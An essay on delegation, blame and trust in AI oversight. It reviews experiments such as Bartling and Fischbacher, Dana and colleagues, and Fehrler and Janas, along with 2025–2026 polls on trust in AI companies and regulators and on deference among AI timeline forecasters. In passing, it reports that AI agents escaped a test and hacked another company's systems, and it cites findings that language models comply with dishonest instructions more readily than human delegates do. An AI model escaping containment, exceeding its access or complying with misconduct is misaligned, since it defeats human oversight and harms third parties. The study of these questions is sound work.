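Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame by letting people pay to punish others. They ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each group had a principal, a delegate and two receivers. The principal could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 for herself, 9 for the delegate and 1 for each receiver. In most versions she could also hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

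These are the average numbers of points that receivers took away in the main version:

| What happened | From the principal | From the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Principal delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Principal delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Principal chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

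A principal who took the unfair split herself therefore lost about $10, and one who got the same split by delegating lost about $3. Principals seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when the receivers could punish and only 17% did when the receivers could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning principals an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

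With punishment, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split when the principal could delegate, and 38% when she could not. In this experiment, delegation changed who took the blame but had little effect on how much harm the receivers suffered. This is a milder result than Hamman and colleagues or Gawn and Innes report.

In another version, the principal could leave the choice to a die instead of to another person, and everyone knew that the die had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. If it did, she lost 2.98 points in punishment, compared with 4.64 when she chose that split herself. Using the die reduced her punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two thirds.

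Delegating can reduce blame even when the delegate has little real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could take $10 from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with a recipient, leaving the intermediary nothing to share. Observers saw all of this and could punish only the dictator, but they still punished him less than they punished a dictator who had kept the recipient's money directly. The managers of an AI company would be in a similar position if they set a release date that left their safety team no time to finish its tests, and then released the model on the basis of the team's incomplete report.

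Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play ten rounds to test whether people learn with practice to hold principals responsible for delegated decisions. The receivers' punishments showed no trend, so the receivers did not learn this. Principals delegated in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and in 66% in the last five. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so no delegate could build a record, and the experiment can't show whether people become less vigilant once a delegate has proved reliable.

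Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility: each player's share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split. Handing the choice to a delegate raised the probability of that split from 39% to 40%, and a delegate who chose it raised the probability to 100%. The principal therefore caused 1 of the 61 percentage points of the increase, which makes her about 2% responsible. Receivers punished her more heavily than this 2% share would suggest, taking about 25% of the points they deducted from the two players from her. But across the different versions, the measure explained punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

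By the same measure, a principal can be almost entirely responsible if everyone knows what her delegate will do. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a ministry will approve a risky model, and the minister then hands the decision to a company that releases 95% of its models. If the company releases this one, the probability of release has risen by 70 percentage points, and the minister caused 65 of them, or 93%. It is doubtful that the public would blame her so heavily. In a version of the experiment where the principal could get the unfair split only by delegating, she lost 1.53 points when she delegated and the delegate chose that split. This is not significantly more than the 1.31 points she lost in the main version.

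The table also shows that receivers hardly punished principals who delegated if the delegate then made the fair choice, although those principals had taken the same gamble with the receivers' money as principals whose delegate chose unfairly. If people judge AI companies and their regulators in this way, a careless company will escape blame until a disaster happens, and so will whoever left the decision to it. This is a problem for risks that seldom materialise. The students in Zurich also knew from the rules who had made each choice, whereas people harmed by an AI system may never find out whether the fault lay with the safety team, the managers who overruled it or the regulator who didn't ask about the risk.

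### Choosing not to know

Blame also depends on what people knew when they acted, which gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) devised the standard experiment on this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. In a comment with the same title, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated it with 54 students at Emory University.

In Larson and Capra's version, a dictator chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. When she can see what the other person gets, A pays that person $1 and B pays them $5. In this condition, 78% of dictators chose B in Larson and Capra's experiment, compared with 74% in the original.

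In the other condition, a coin flip has already decided whether the other person's payments are as above or swapped. If they are swapped, option A is best for both people. The dictator can find out for free which it is before she chooses. About half of the dictators in each experiment chose not to find out. When the two people's interests conflicted, every dictator who had not found out took the $6. The share of fair choices fell to 37% in the original and 22% in the replication.

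Dictators in the original experiment had to click a button to find out what the other person would be paid, so some may have stayed ignorant for more innocent reasons, such as laziness, haste or a feeling that doing nothing was less blameworthy than acting. Larson and Capra instead gave each dictator two folders, one that showed the other person's payments and one that hid them, so that both choices required an action and took the same effort. They also paid participants in a way that kept even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The result held up, although only 27 of the 54 students were dictators.

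The effect is smaller in the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The evidence fits the idea that people avoid information to have an excuse for selfishness and still think well of themselves. Dana and colleagues had likewise concluded that many people act fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. But the experiments show more clearly that people avoid information than why they do. As late as 2021, Exley and Kessler described their study, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, as the first direct test of whether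 concern for one's image causes the avoidance.

Wilful ignorance differs from the rational ignorance of Downs's voters, who only want to save effort. The dictators could have had the information without reading or paying for anything, and they avoided it because it might have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. They resemble a manager who decides not to commission a test that could delay a release, or an official who doesn't ask a company for results that would oblige him to act. Making the information easier to get would do little to change their behaviour, since it was already so easy to get. Giving it to them unasked works better, judging by how many dictators chose fairly when the payments were in plain view. This supports rules that require certain tests and send the results to named people, who then can't claim ignorance.

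These experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. A dictator who opened the folder learned the exact truth at once, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities takes weeks, costs money and may be inconclusive. Anyone who would rather not know therefore has respectable reasons for not running it. On the other hand, an executive who ignores a warning may later face a court or an inquiry, while nobody could hold an anonymous dictator to account. The experiments can't show which difference matters more.

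### Asking a panel or asking its members

A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can question several experts separately and decide for itself, or it can appoint a panel to decide. *Delegation to a Group* (Fehrler and Janas, 2021) compared these arrangements in an experiment at the University of Konstanz. The 324 participants earned an average of €17.41 in about 80 minutes.

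Each group had one principal and two experts. The decision was whether a hidden jar was red or blue, and the principal earned 50 points, worth €1.25, if it was correct. Only the experts could look to find out the colour. Half of them were competent and always learned the colour when they looked. The others learned it only one time in ten. A look was free in some sessions and cost 10 or 30 points in others.

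The experts had no stake in the decision itself. Each earned more the more competent he appeared to an observer, who knew the true colour and saw either his advice to the principal or the panel's verdict. Fehrler and Janas chose this payment scheme because real experts care about their reputations. The scheme also gives an expert who knows nothing a reason to bluff.

Many experts did bluff. Those who didn't know the colour admitted it in only 36% of their messages to the principal, compared with 78% of their private messages to each other when they sat on a panel. Those who did know almost always told the truth either way. Suppose one expert knows that the jar is red and the other is guessing. When both report to the principal, the guesser says "red" half the time, and she gets the right answer. The other half of the time he says "blue", and she has no way to choose between the two reports,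 so she is right in 75% of cases overall. On a panel, the guesser can admit that he doesn't know and follow his colleague, so they are always right. Bluffing to the principal also became more common with experience, as admissions fell from 44% in the first five rounds to 30% in the next five.

Members of a panel may leave the work to each other because they share the credit for a correct decision. Fehrler and Janas's model predicts that when a look costs 30 points, all competent experts will pay for it if the principal asks them individually and none will pay if they sit on a panel. In the experiment, 70% paid when asked individually and 60% paid when on a panel. Given how the observers rated panels, a look raised a competent member's expected earnings by only about 15 points, so the 60% who paid lost money on average. When Fehrler and Janas asked experts in these sessions what had influenced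 them, 87% of the answers mentioned their own competence and only 3% mentioned whether they were on a panel, which suggests that few experts considered free riding.

As a result, the panels did better than the model predicted. They made significantly more correct decisions than principals with separate advisers when a look was free and when it cost 30 points, but the difference was not significant when it cost 10 points.

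When principals could choose for the last three rounds, however, only 25% to 37% delegated to the panel, depending on the cost of a look. Some may have liked being in charge, so Fehrler and Janas ran another version in which the panel only made a recommendation and the principal kept the final say. Even then, 54% preferred to hear from the experts one by one, though principals who received a panel's recommendation followed it 98.5% of the time. One reason principals gave afterwards was curiosity about what each expert would say.

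The result supports letting experts on AI risk talk privately among themselves before they advise. But the experts in Konstanz didn't care whether the jar was red or blue, while an expert who works for an AI company or has long campaigned against one cares about the verdict. Privacy helps honest members admit ignorance, but it would also let a biased member press colleagues unseen. Experts would also have more opportunity to free ride on a panel of more than two people with months of testing to do, instead of a single look to buy.

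A principal who sees only a joint verdict also learns less about each member, which makes it harder to decide whom to appoint next time. That loss was small in the Konstanz experiment, where the principal learned the true colour after every round, but it would matter more when the verdict concerns the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Giving the order to a machine

In the experiments described so far, the delegate was a person or a die, but people can now delegate to AI systems that follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) warn, based on earlier experiments, that people are more likely to ask an AI system than a human delegate to engage in profitable misconduct, and that the AI system is more likely to comply.

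Their own experiment used a die-reporting task, in which a false report of a die roll can earn money. The 600 principals told a human delegate or one of three large language models how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy, and did not roll or report anything themselves. The resulting dishonesty could cost a charity money, and delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to people did. An instruction to favour profit never has to mention lying. A manager gives a similar instruction when asking an AI system to write up a model's safety tests and adding that keeping to the release date matters most.

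Purcell and colleagues then showed the instructions to 300 observers. An observer could pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the principal's gain and gave it to the charity. The more unethical the instruction, the more likely observers were to flag it. They were as likely to flag an instruction given to a machine as an equally unethical one given to a human. Because principals made more unethical requests of AI systems, observers flagged more of those requests, and in this setting the extra flags fully offset the harm of delegating to AI.

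A self-interested observer would never have flagged anything, since she paid and the charity benefited. The receivers in Zurich were similarly willing to pay. When the principal had chosen the unfair split, 52 of 71 chose to punish, although this would cost them their last point. They had suffered the harm themselves and may have wanted revenge. Purcell and colleagues' observers were outsiders, so their flagging shows that some real people will pay to protect strangers, which the self-interested users in the models never do.

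An employee who reports an AI company is in a much harder position than these observers, who saw the full instruction and only had to judge it. Inside a company, the decision to cut a test short may be spread over several meetings, and the people who understand it are mostly those who took part. A whistleblower also risks more than the small payment that observers gave up to flag an instruction. She may lose her job and the goodwill of everyone else in a small industry. Purcell and colleagues recommend that institutions protect whistleblowers, which would bring what they risk closer to what the observers gave up.

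Their observers could also rely on the flag to work. Flagging took the money from the principal and gave it to the charity, without the observer having to persuade a regulator or answer company lawyers. It worked even after the principal had given the order, because the harm was a sum of money that someone could pay back. A report about an AI model that could help somebody build a weapon has to arrive before the model's release and reach a person with the power to stop it.

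## Surveys of whom the public trusts on AI risk

Laboratory experiments show how a few hundred people behave when they have to delegate, punish or report. In surveys, thousands of people answer direct questions about AI companies and governments. Their answers are better evidence of whom people want in charge of AI safety, but they reveal little about whether people check on those they trust.

### What Americans said in autumn 2026

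US pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems and major AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20 and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, came out on September 30. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on October 8. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, which ran from October 9 to 13 and had a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions asked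 of only half the sample.

| Asked about | Question (shortened) | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | How much do you trust them? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI companies | Do you worry that they have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | Yes 73% | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times |
| Political parties | Which do you trust to handle AI? | Democrats 26%, Republicans 19%, neither 49% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
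| President Trump | Do you approve of how he is handling AI? | Disapprove 67% | AP-NORC, in Fortune |
| Federal government | Is it doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough: two-thirds; about right: 22% | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH |
| Federal government | How important is it that it keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important: about 80% | AP-NORC, in Fortune |
| Independent standards | Should AI companies have to meet them, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

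Only the questions about company leaders and political parties use the word "trust". The others measure worry, approval or a wish for action, and people can worry about a company they basically trust. Even a question about trust can be vague. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a single question from November 13, asked about the leaders of major AI companies without naming any task. A respondent might think an executive honors his contracts but doubt he would hold back a profitable model because of a worrying test result.

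Americans are about as sceptical of businesses that use AI as they are of the people who build it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust fell much more sharply among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Neither party has gained much from this scepticism. In April, about half of Americans trusted neither party on AI, and the rest were split roughly evenly. In October, half still trusted neither, though the Democrats had moved ahead.

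### Distrust of companies and support for standards

In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 60% had little or no trust in the leaders and also supported the standards. These people think the companies may well cut corners, so it makes sense for them to want somebody to check.

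At least 10% of adults must have both trusted the leaders and wanted the standards, which is at least four in ten of those who trusted the leaders. Holding both views is also reasonable, because high stakes can justify checking even a trusted delegate, and 73% in this poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Respondents also gave up nothing by saying yes. The question mentioned a drawback, slower AI development, but most of them would have welcomed it. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of how much people would pay, in taxes or higher prices, for capable inspectors.

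The question also didn't specify who would write the standards or test the companies against them, so respondents could imagine whichever body they trusted most. In practice, an agency, institute or audit firm would have to do this work, and people might distrust any of these as much as they distrust the companies. Support would probably fall if pollsters named one, but perhaps not far, because most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times said that federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. People who want such standards still want to delegate, but to someone other than the company.

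### Scientists and AI experts

People could trust scientists on AI risk instead of companies or politicians. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) groups the respondents by how much authority they grant to science. The measure combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

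| | Science has low authority | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports AI research | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Supports federal funding for it | 32% | 45% | 62% |
| Supports industry funding for it | 42% | 50% | 65% |
| Sees AI as beneficial to society (top two answers) | 18% | 22% | 37% |
| Sees AI as risky for society (top two answers) | 53% | 44% | 48% |

People who grant science high authority are much more likely to support AI research and to expect benefits from it. But almost half of them put the risk to society in one of the top two categories, only slightly fewer than among people who grant science little authority. Respect for science therefore seems to do little to calm people's fears about the results of AI research. The link with support is also partly built into the measure, since someone who believes that technology generally benefits society is likely to want more AI research.

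These questions are about science as an institution. Someone who respects scientists may be picturing a university laboratory, while many AI researchers work for the companies whose leaders only 24% trust. To find out how people rate AI scientists, a survey would have to ask about them specifically and ask the same questions about another group, such as climate scientists. It would also help to ask separately about researchers inside and outside AI companies. The public wants experts to have a large part in policy. On average, respondents in Wisconsin's survey thought 57% of the public debate about AI policy should be about the science and 42% about the public's values.

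Another way to look for deference is to compare what experts and the public believe. If people adopted AI experts' views, the two groups would have similar expectations, but *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports large differences. It cites 2024 Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. When another group of researchers asked for forecasts of what AI would be able to do, the public's answers agreed with the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress.

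The public has not adopted these experts' opinions, but the surveys don't show why. Some people may have heard what the experts think and discounted it because the experts' careers depend on AI, as Hardwig would allow. Most people have probably never come across the experts' views, and so haven't made a judgement about whom to trust.

### Comparing countries

Americans are unusually doubtful that their government will regulate AI responsibly. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to do so. This was the lowest figure among the countries Stanford HAI lists, just below Japan's 32% and Hungary's 33%. The average was 54%, and the highest figures were in Southeast Asia, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia.

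In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked people how likely their national government would be to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately if they became available, to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly (OECD, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). On average, 42% answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, which the OECD counted as "likely". The share was about the same in 2023.

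Several countries appear in both surveys:

| Country | Trusts the government to regulate AI responsibly: Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | Thinks appropriate regulation likely: OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 67% | 55% |
| Switzerland | 55% | 60% |
| Ireland | 49% | 30% |
| Australia | 46% | 54% |
| South Korea | 46% | 54% |

Ireland comes slightly ahead of Australia and South Korea in the first survey and 24 points behind them in the second. The surveys reached different people, and the difference between their questions may also matter. The OECD asked people how likely it is that regulation will be "appropriate" and help businesses as well as citizens. Someone who expects the government to overregulate new technology would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who expects it to do nothing. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people want stricter rules. Large differences between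 countries, such as the one between Singapore and the United States, are probably real, but a country's exact rank depends heavily on the question.

In the spring of 2025, the same season as the Ipsos survey, 44% of Americans told Pew that they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than Ipsos found. Almost as many Americans, 43%, trusted the European Union to do it. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Many people are apparently willing to rely on regulators they did not elect and cannot remove, which matters because a handful of American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

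High trust can mean that a government regulates well or that its citizens don't ask many questions, and the surveys can't show which. The OECD also found that within countries, people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic than countries with low trust. Comparisons between countries can therefore mislead about individuals.

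### Wording and events

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI was doing good or harm, and the share giving the negative answer ranged from 39% to 57%. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, with almost nobody in between. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and just over half did, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% saw a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. When Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm than good.

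A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that most Americans think AI is bad for society, while a company could truthfully say that most do not think it does more harm than good. Poll results on the gravest risk, human extinction, also appear to conflict. Almost three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but only 33% told ABC that the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction. These results are compatible, because people often worry about things they consider unlikely.

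Answers to questions about regulation also depend on the options pollsters offer. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project asked people in all 50 US states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far, while more than a third were not sure. When the ABC question of October 2026 asked about the government's current efforts, two-thirds said "not enough". Opinion may have hardened in between, but some of the difference probably arises because the 2025 survey let people say they were not sure, and many did.

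In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review earlier surveys, mostly from North America and Europe. They warn that results depend heavily on how and when pollsters ask.

They also found that people support regulation and careful management of AI but have only low to middling trust in technology companies and governments to provide it, a pattern repeated in the 2026 polls.

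Events seem to have moved opinion less than one might expect. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who saw more harm than good in AI was 53%, little changed since March despite the incidents of the summer. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August poll had a similar margin of error, this 3-point rise could be due to chance, since a difference would need to be about 4 points to stand out. Changes over a year are clearer. In Gallup's surveys, the share who said that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level.

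### An experiment on delegation and control

Survey experiments can show what causes trust to rise or fall, which ordinary polls can't. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same thing, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the description. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used this method in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* to test ideas from principal–agent theory on 1,198 people in the United Kingdom.

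Each participant read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. One version described officials doing the work, as they do now. Another described an AI system doing it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. Three more versions described the same benefits and added a problem:

- Dependency: the government loses the staff and skills to do the work itself, so it can't easily go back.
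- Contestability: people may be unable to challenge the system's decisions effectively.
- Assessability: outsiders can't see how the system reaches its decisions.

The version that mentioned only benefits raised average trust in government to 3.71, from 3.21 in the version about officials. But it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding any of the three problems lowered trust below its level in the version about officials and raised the sense of losing control to about 5.4. In the dependency version, 82% of answers about losing control were above the middle of the scale, compared with 45% in the version about officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

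People in this experiment trusted the delegate less when they learned that nobody could check it. The delegate was an AI system working for the government, so the result applies only by analogy to a company's safety team or an outside evaluator. But an evaluator that the public can't assess, replace or challenge has the same three problems as that system.

It is less clear whether participants were responding to the particular problem they had read about. The three quite different problems had almost identical effects on the sense of control (5.43, 5.36 and 5.43), and any paragraph of bad news might have had the same effect. A pre-test by Wuttke and colleagues with 301 people partly addresses this concern, since each text changed the belief it was meant to change. For example, those who read about dependency agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. But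 they were compared with people who had read about officials, so the pre-test doesn't rule out that the texts made people gloomier in general and therefore more likely to agree with all such statements.

The experiment also tested only the loss of oversight. No version described an AI system with a working appeals process or a competent inspector, so the results can't show how much trust such safeguards would restore. A similar experiment on AI companies could describe a new model and vary whether an outside evaluator had approved it, who had paid the evaluator, and whether a second evaluator disagreed. If people are good at delegating, approval should raise their trust less when the company chose and paid the evaluator. If approval raises trust by the same amount whoever gives it, companies will have little reason to choose a strict evaluator.

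### Whether distrust leads to checking

In the models, distrust makes a principal check more if she would gain something by checking. Pollsters find plenty of distrust, but they seldom ask what people do about it. Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI, and the vast majority of them are about people's knowledge and beliefs. They point out that what people think does not translate directly into how they act.

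Attention to the news is the closest these polls come to a measure of monitoring. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. This is weak monitoring at best, because the respondents were reporting on themselves and the news was an announcement by the companies. Reading the news can still help, but only if voters and customers act on the alarms that journalists raise.

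General knowledge of AI is also fairly common. In Gallup's survey, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Across the countries in the OECD's survey, 40% said they could explain the term to someone else and only 8% were unfamiliar with it. But someone can know a lot about AI without knowing which body is supposed to check AI companies, and citizens need to know that to find out whether anyone is doing it. Users also can't reward regulators for a good reputation, as one of the evolutionary models requires, if they have never heard of them. A pollster could test this by asking people which organisations examine AI models before release. Including an invented organisation in the list of answers would catch people who claim to recognise everything.

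Distrustful people could also protect themselves by avoiding AI, but many don't. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI, more than 60% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Gallup notes that young adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH suggests a reason, since 57% said AI was bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally. Someone who holds both views is like the user in the models who gains from an unsafe system while other people bear most of the harm. Her distrust gives her a reason to want regulation but little reason to stop using the product.

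People learn from faults they can see. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53% of Americans said they had seen an AI system give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% knew that even a definitive answer might be wrong. They learned some of this just by using the systems, but using them would teach people nothing about a company's tests for weapons risks.

There is better evidence that distrust goes with a demand for regulation, though it is only a correlation. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and 80% said that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate it. Among independents, the figures were 75% and 66%. Republicans were less critical of the president, and 54% of them wanted more regulation. So the groups most critical of Trump's handling of AI were also the most likely to want his government to do more. However, the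 two answers overlap, because saying that the government does too little is also a way of criticising the president.

Distrust can't fully explain the demand either. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents said companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and people held this view in all 30 countries, including those where most people trusted the government to regulate AI. The groups that hear most about AI also don't always want the most regulation. In 2025, 62% of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in the survey of the 50 states, 51% of the older group worried that federal regulation would not go far enough, compared with 38% of the younger group.

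To find out what distrust causes, researchers would have to vary it randomly across people and observe what they do. They could show half of a sample a true news story about a company breaking its own safety policy, then offer everyone a link to the company's risk report and a petition for stricter regulation. Downs's argument about rational ignorance suggests that the story would lead many more people to sign the petition than to read the report, because signing takes only a few seconds.

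## Whom people working on AI risk defer to, and how reliable those experts are

People who work on AI risk know far more about it than most poll respondents, but they take many of their opinions from each other. This is best documented for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone such as doing most human work. Someone who expects that milestone in three years will usually want companies and governments to act sooner than someone who expects it in thirty.

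### Whom they name

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted timelines had worked them out for themselves. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered an accompanying survey about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines.

The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Four more researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, were also named far more often than the rest. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so three of the five leading names may be little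 more than one source.

Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not have been typical even of the two forums' users. Some may also have claimed to think for themselves because that answer is more flattering. It is also hard to separate deference from independent judgement. Clarke imagines someone who spends 30 minutes putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework without knowing whether she accepts its assumptions. That person could describe the result as her own view or as Cotra's.

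Newer, anecdotal evidence shows that leading forecasters defer too. Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2026 he estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers' productivity was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers he respects. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his own numbers again and decided that he was close to Lifland. By contrast, a commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts would not lengthen this estimate by much.

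### Ten people and one source

The main argument for deference is that nobody has time to do everything. Steve Newman told a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists that "it's becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments" (Pariser, 2026, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*). If 20 safety researchers each spent three months building a model of AI progress, that would take five years of combined work that could have gone into making AI safer. Clarke adds that it may not be bad for a group to share an assumption about timelines, since other groups will have different ones.

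Deference causes problems when listeners mistake it for independent agreement. Clarke worried that people were treating each other's timelines as separate evidence when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", and that this would make them overconfident.

Suppose a listener thinks AI is as likely as not to be able to do most office work by 2035, and then hears ten people say that it will. Assume that anyone who studies the question properly is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If all ten have studied it independently, each opinion doubles the odds, which rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if only one of them studied it and the other nine repeat what he said, the nine add nothing, as Goldman's analysis implies, and the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the ten got their views from three independent forecasters, the odds are 8 to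 1, or 89%. The listener can't tell which of these cases she is in unless people say whom they rely on, so Clarke asked people to say this.

It can be hard to tell when forecasts share a source. Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026) that the timing of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Someone who reads the scenario, hears Kokotajlo interviewed, and talks to a colleague who has also read it has encountered the same forecast three times.

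The same problem can arise within a single forecast. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to predict the automation of coding, based on the length of the tasks AI can do, its boost to programmers and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer "independently", but the same few people chose the numbers for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he set some of his numbers. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if three separate teams had made the predictions.

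In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of leaders in the field, a critic raised a similar doubt, suggesting that memos circulated at the leaders' meeting had shaped their answers. The reply was that the memos had probably influenced some of them, but that many had already thought about the questions and had probably answered before engaging with the memos. Recording the answers before circulating any memos would have ruled out this influence.

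### Checking a few claims deeply

Hardwig thought that a layperson could check an expert only by asking other experts. Karnofsky (2021) describes a partial alternative in *Minimal-trust investigations*. He says that 99% of what he believes depends on some form of trust, but that he occasionally stops trusting anyone on a narrow question and investigates it until he can keep up with the experts.

His main example comes from GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The usual case for insecticide-treated bednets is that they cost a few dollars and that rigorous trials found they saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review behind that figure and many of the trials in it. In some trials, staff visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people were using the nets, which modern charities don't do. The last trial ended in 2001, and none tested the long-lasting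 nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

He and his colleagues therefore looked for current data on all these points and visited places where charities were distributing nets. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria, so they added no evidence beyond the trials.

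Karnofsky concluded that people used their nets properly about 60–80% of the time, much as in the trials, and that the usual case for nets held up fairly well. Most of GiveWell's investigations left more doubt than this one.

Karnofsky studies a small part of a subject deeply, and the main benefit is learning whom to trust on the rest. He looks for people who reason well about the part he studied, and cares less about whether they agree with him than about whether they are thoughtful, open-minded and responsive. A journalist could do the same with an AI company's risk report by choosing one claim, such as how often users get past the safeguards, and tracing it back to the raw results. Karnofsky admits that the method can mislead, because the investigator may misunderstand the part she studies, and an excellent expert may never have looked at it closely.

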